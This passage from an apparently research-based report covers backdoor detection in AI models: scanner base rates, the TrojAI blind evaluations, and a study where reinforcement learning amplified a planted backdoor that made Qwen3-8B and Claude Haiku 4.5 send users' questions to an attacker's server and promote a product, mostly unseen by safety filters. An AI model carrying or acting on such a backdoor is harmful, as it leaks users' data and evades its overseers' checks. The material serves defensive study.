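Of the 94,917 models that the scanner does not flag, 12 are poisoned, so a model that passes has about a one in 7,900 chance of being poisoned, down from one in 1,000 before the scan. This assumes that attackers have not tested their models against the same scanner.

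A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the scanner and its mistakes are unrelated to the scanner's, it would flag about 77 of the 88 poisoned models and 250 of the 4,995 clean models that the scanner flagged. About 24% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned, but requiring both flags would miss 23 of the 100 poisoned models. If the second test instead repeated half of the scanner's false alarms, only 3% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned.

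Different detection tests may well make the same mistakes. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as linking cows to grassy backgrounds, that more than one detector will mistakenly flag as a planted trigger. Two tests with different assumptions, such as a search for memorised text and a comparison of weights, are more likely to err independently than two versions of trigger inversion.

### TrojAI's blind tests

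The largest evaluation of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned, for tasks ranging from recognising images to detecting malicious software. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

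In each round, research teams received labelled models to develop their detectors on. NIST then ran the detectors on hidden models, without internet access or help from the teams. AUROC became the main measure of how well a detector told poisoned models from clean ones. The table shows the best trigger inversion results in six rounds.

| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
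| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores make detectors look more useful than they would be in large-scale screening. If the scores of clean and poisoned models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch about 67% of poisoned models at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 41% at 1%. When half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, most alarms are correct even at the 5% false positive rate.

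Detectors built for one round of the evaluation often failed on models from other rounds. The evaluators tested detectors from three image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds. One team's December detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two. Several of another team's December detectors still worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February ones. That team's February detectors did well on the August models and passably on the December ones, but by then the team had already worked with models from both rounds.

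New triggers may not be the only reason for the failures, because the rounds also differed in other ways. Reese and colleagues found that detectors were also very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Adapting a technique from images to text required substantial further work.

Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to find. In the language model round, four detectors separated the 12 hidden models perfectly. When the evaluators tried these detectors on 12 poisoned models whose triggers all succeeded less than 95% of the time, the worst result was close to guessing. In a question-answering round, however, detectors typically lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on weaker backdoors.

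The report's summary states that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores in the language model round seem to contradict this, but that round had only 12 hidden models. Its triggers and target outputs were also fixed strings, so the scores provide little evidence about semantic or date-based triggers.

Combining detectors did not reliably solve the problem. Different detectors' outputs had average correlations above 0.6, and some pairs were almost identical. Part of this agreement is harmless, since two accurate detectors should usually agree. But in one analysis, combined detectors did well on the models used to build them and were less consistent on new models than the best single detectors. In another analysis, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

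### Training after a scan

A scan's result applies only to the weights that were scanned. Later training can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to a task, and training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included poisoned examples, which taught the models to send a user's question to an attacker's server and use the server's reply.

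After this step, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. At a rate of 0.2%, a tester who tried 200 prompts would have a 67% chance of seeing no contact. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with clean data and an unaltered scoring system. Because the server returned correct answers, contacting it raised the models' scores, so training made them contact it more often.

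Qwen3-8B did not contact the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. The rate reached about 20% on questions from other datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on about 98% of training questions and 13% of others.

The researchers also planted a version triggered by an ordinary instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. On new questions, the rate at which Qwen3-8B contacted the server rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger, but also contacted the server in about 7% of cases without it. A tester who tried 100 ordinary prompts after training would almost certainly notice these untriggered contacts.

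The attack requires the model to have internet access during training and the attacker's server to stay online. In these experiments, the server also had the answer to every training and test question, which is the best case for an attacker. A Qwen3-8B model trained with a lower share of poisoned examples (2%) had not developed the habit after 600 steps. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress planted behaviours that lower the score.

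Nobody ran a backdoor scanner on the models before reinforcement learning. A scanner might have found traces that ordinary prompts did not reveal, but a clean result at that stage would not have shown that the final model was safe. A clean early scan also does not show that a model is safe if its planted behaviour appears after ordinary fine-tuning, or if it later receives a poisoned adapter. A company that changes a model's weights therefore needs to scan it again.

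The attacker can also use the server's replies to teach the model new behaviour. When the replies contained instructions to recommend a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to 103 new questions, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. The method failed with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the advertisement.

Records of a model's actions during training could reveal the attack, but general safety checks missed most of it. Lai and colleagues gave a sample of 409 records from Claude Haiku 4.5's training to Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content. It flagged 13, none of which involved the server. In another spot check, a language model acting as an auditor flagged 22 records, only one of which was a real case. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual commands would probably have noticed the calls to the server.
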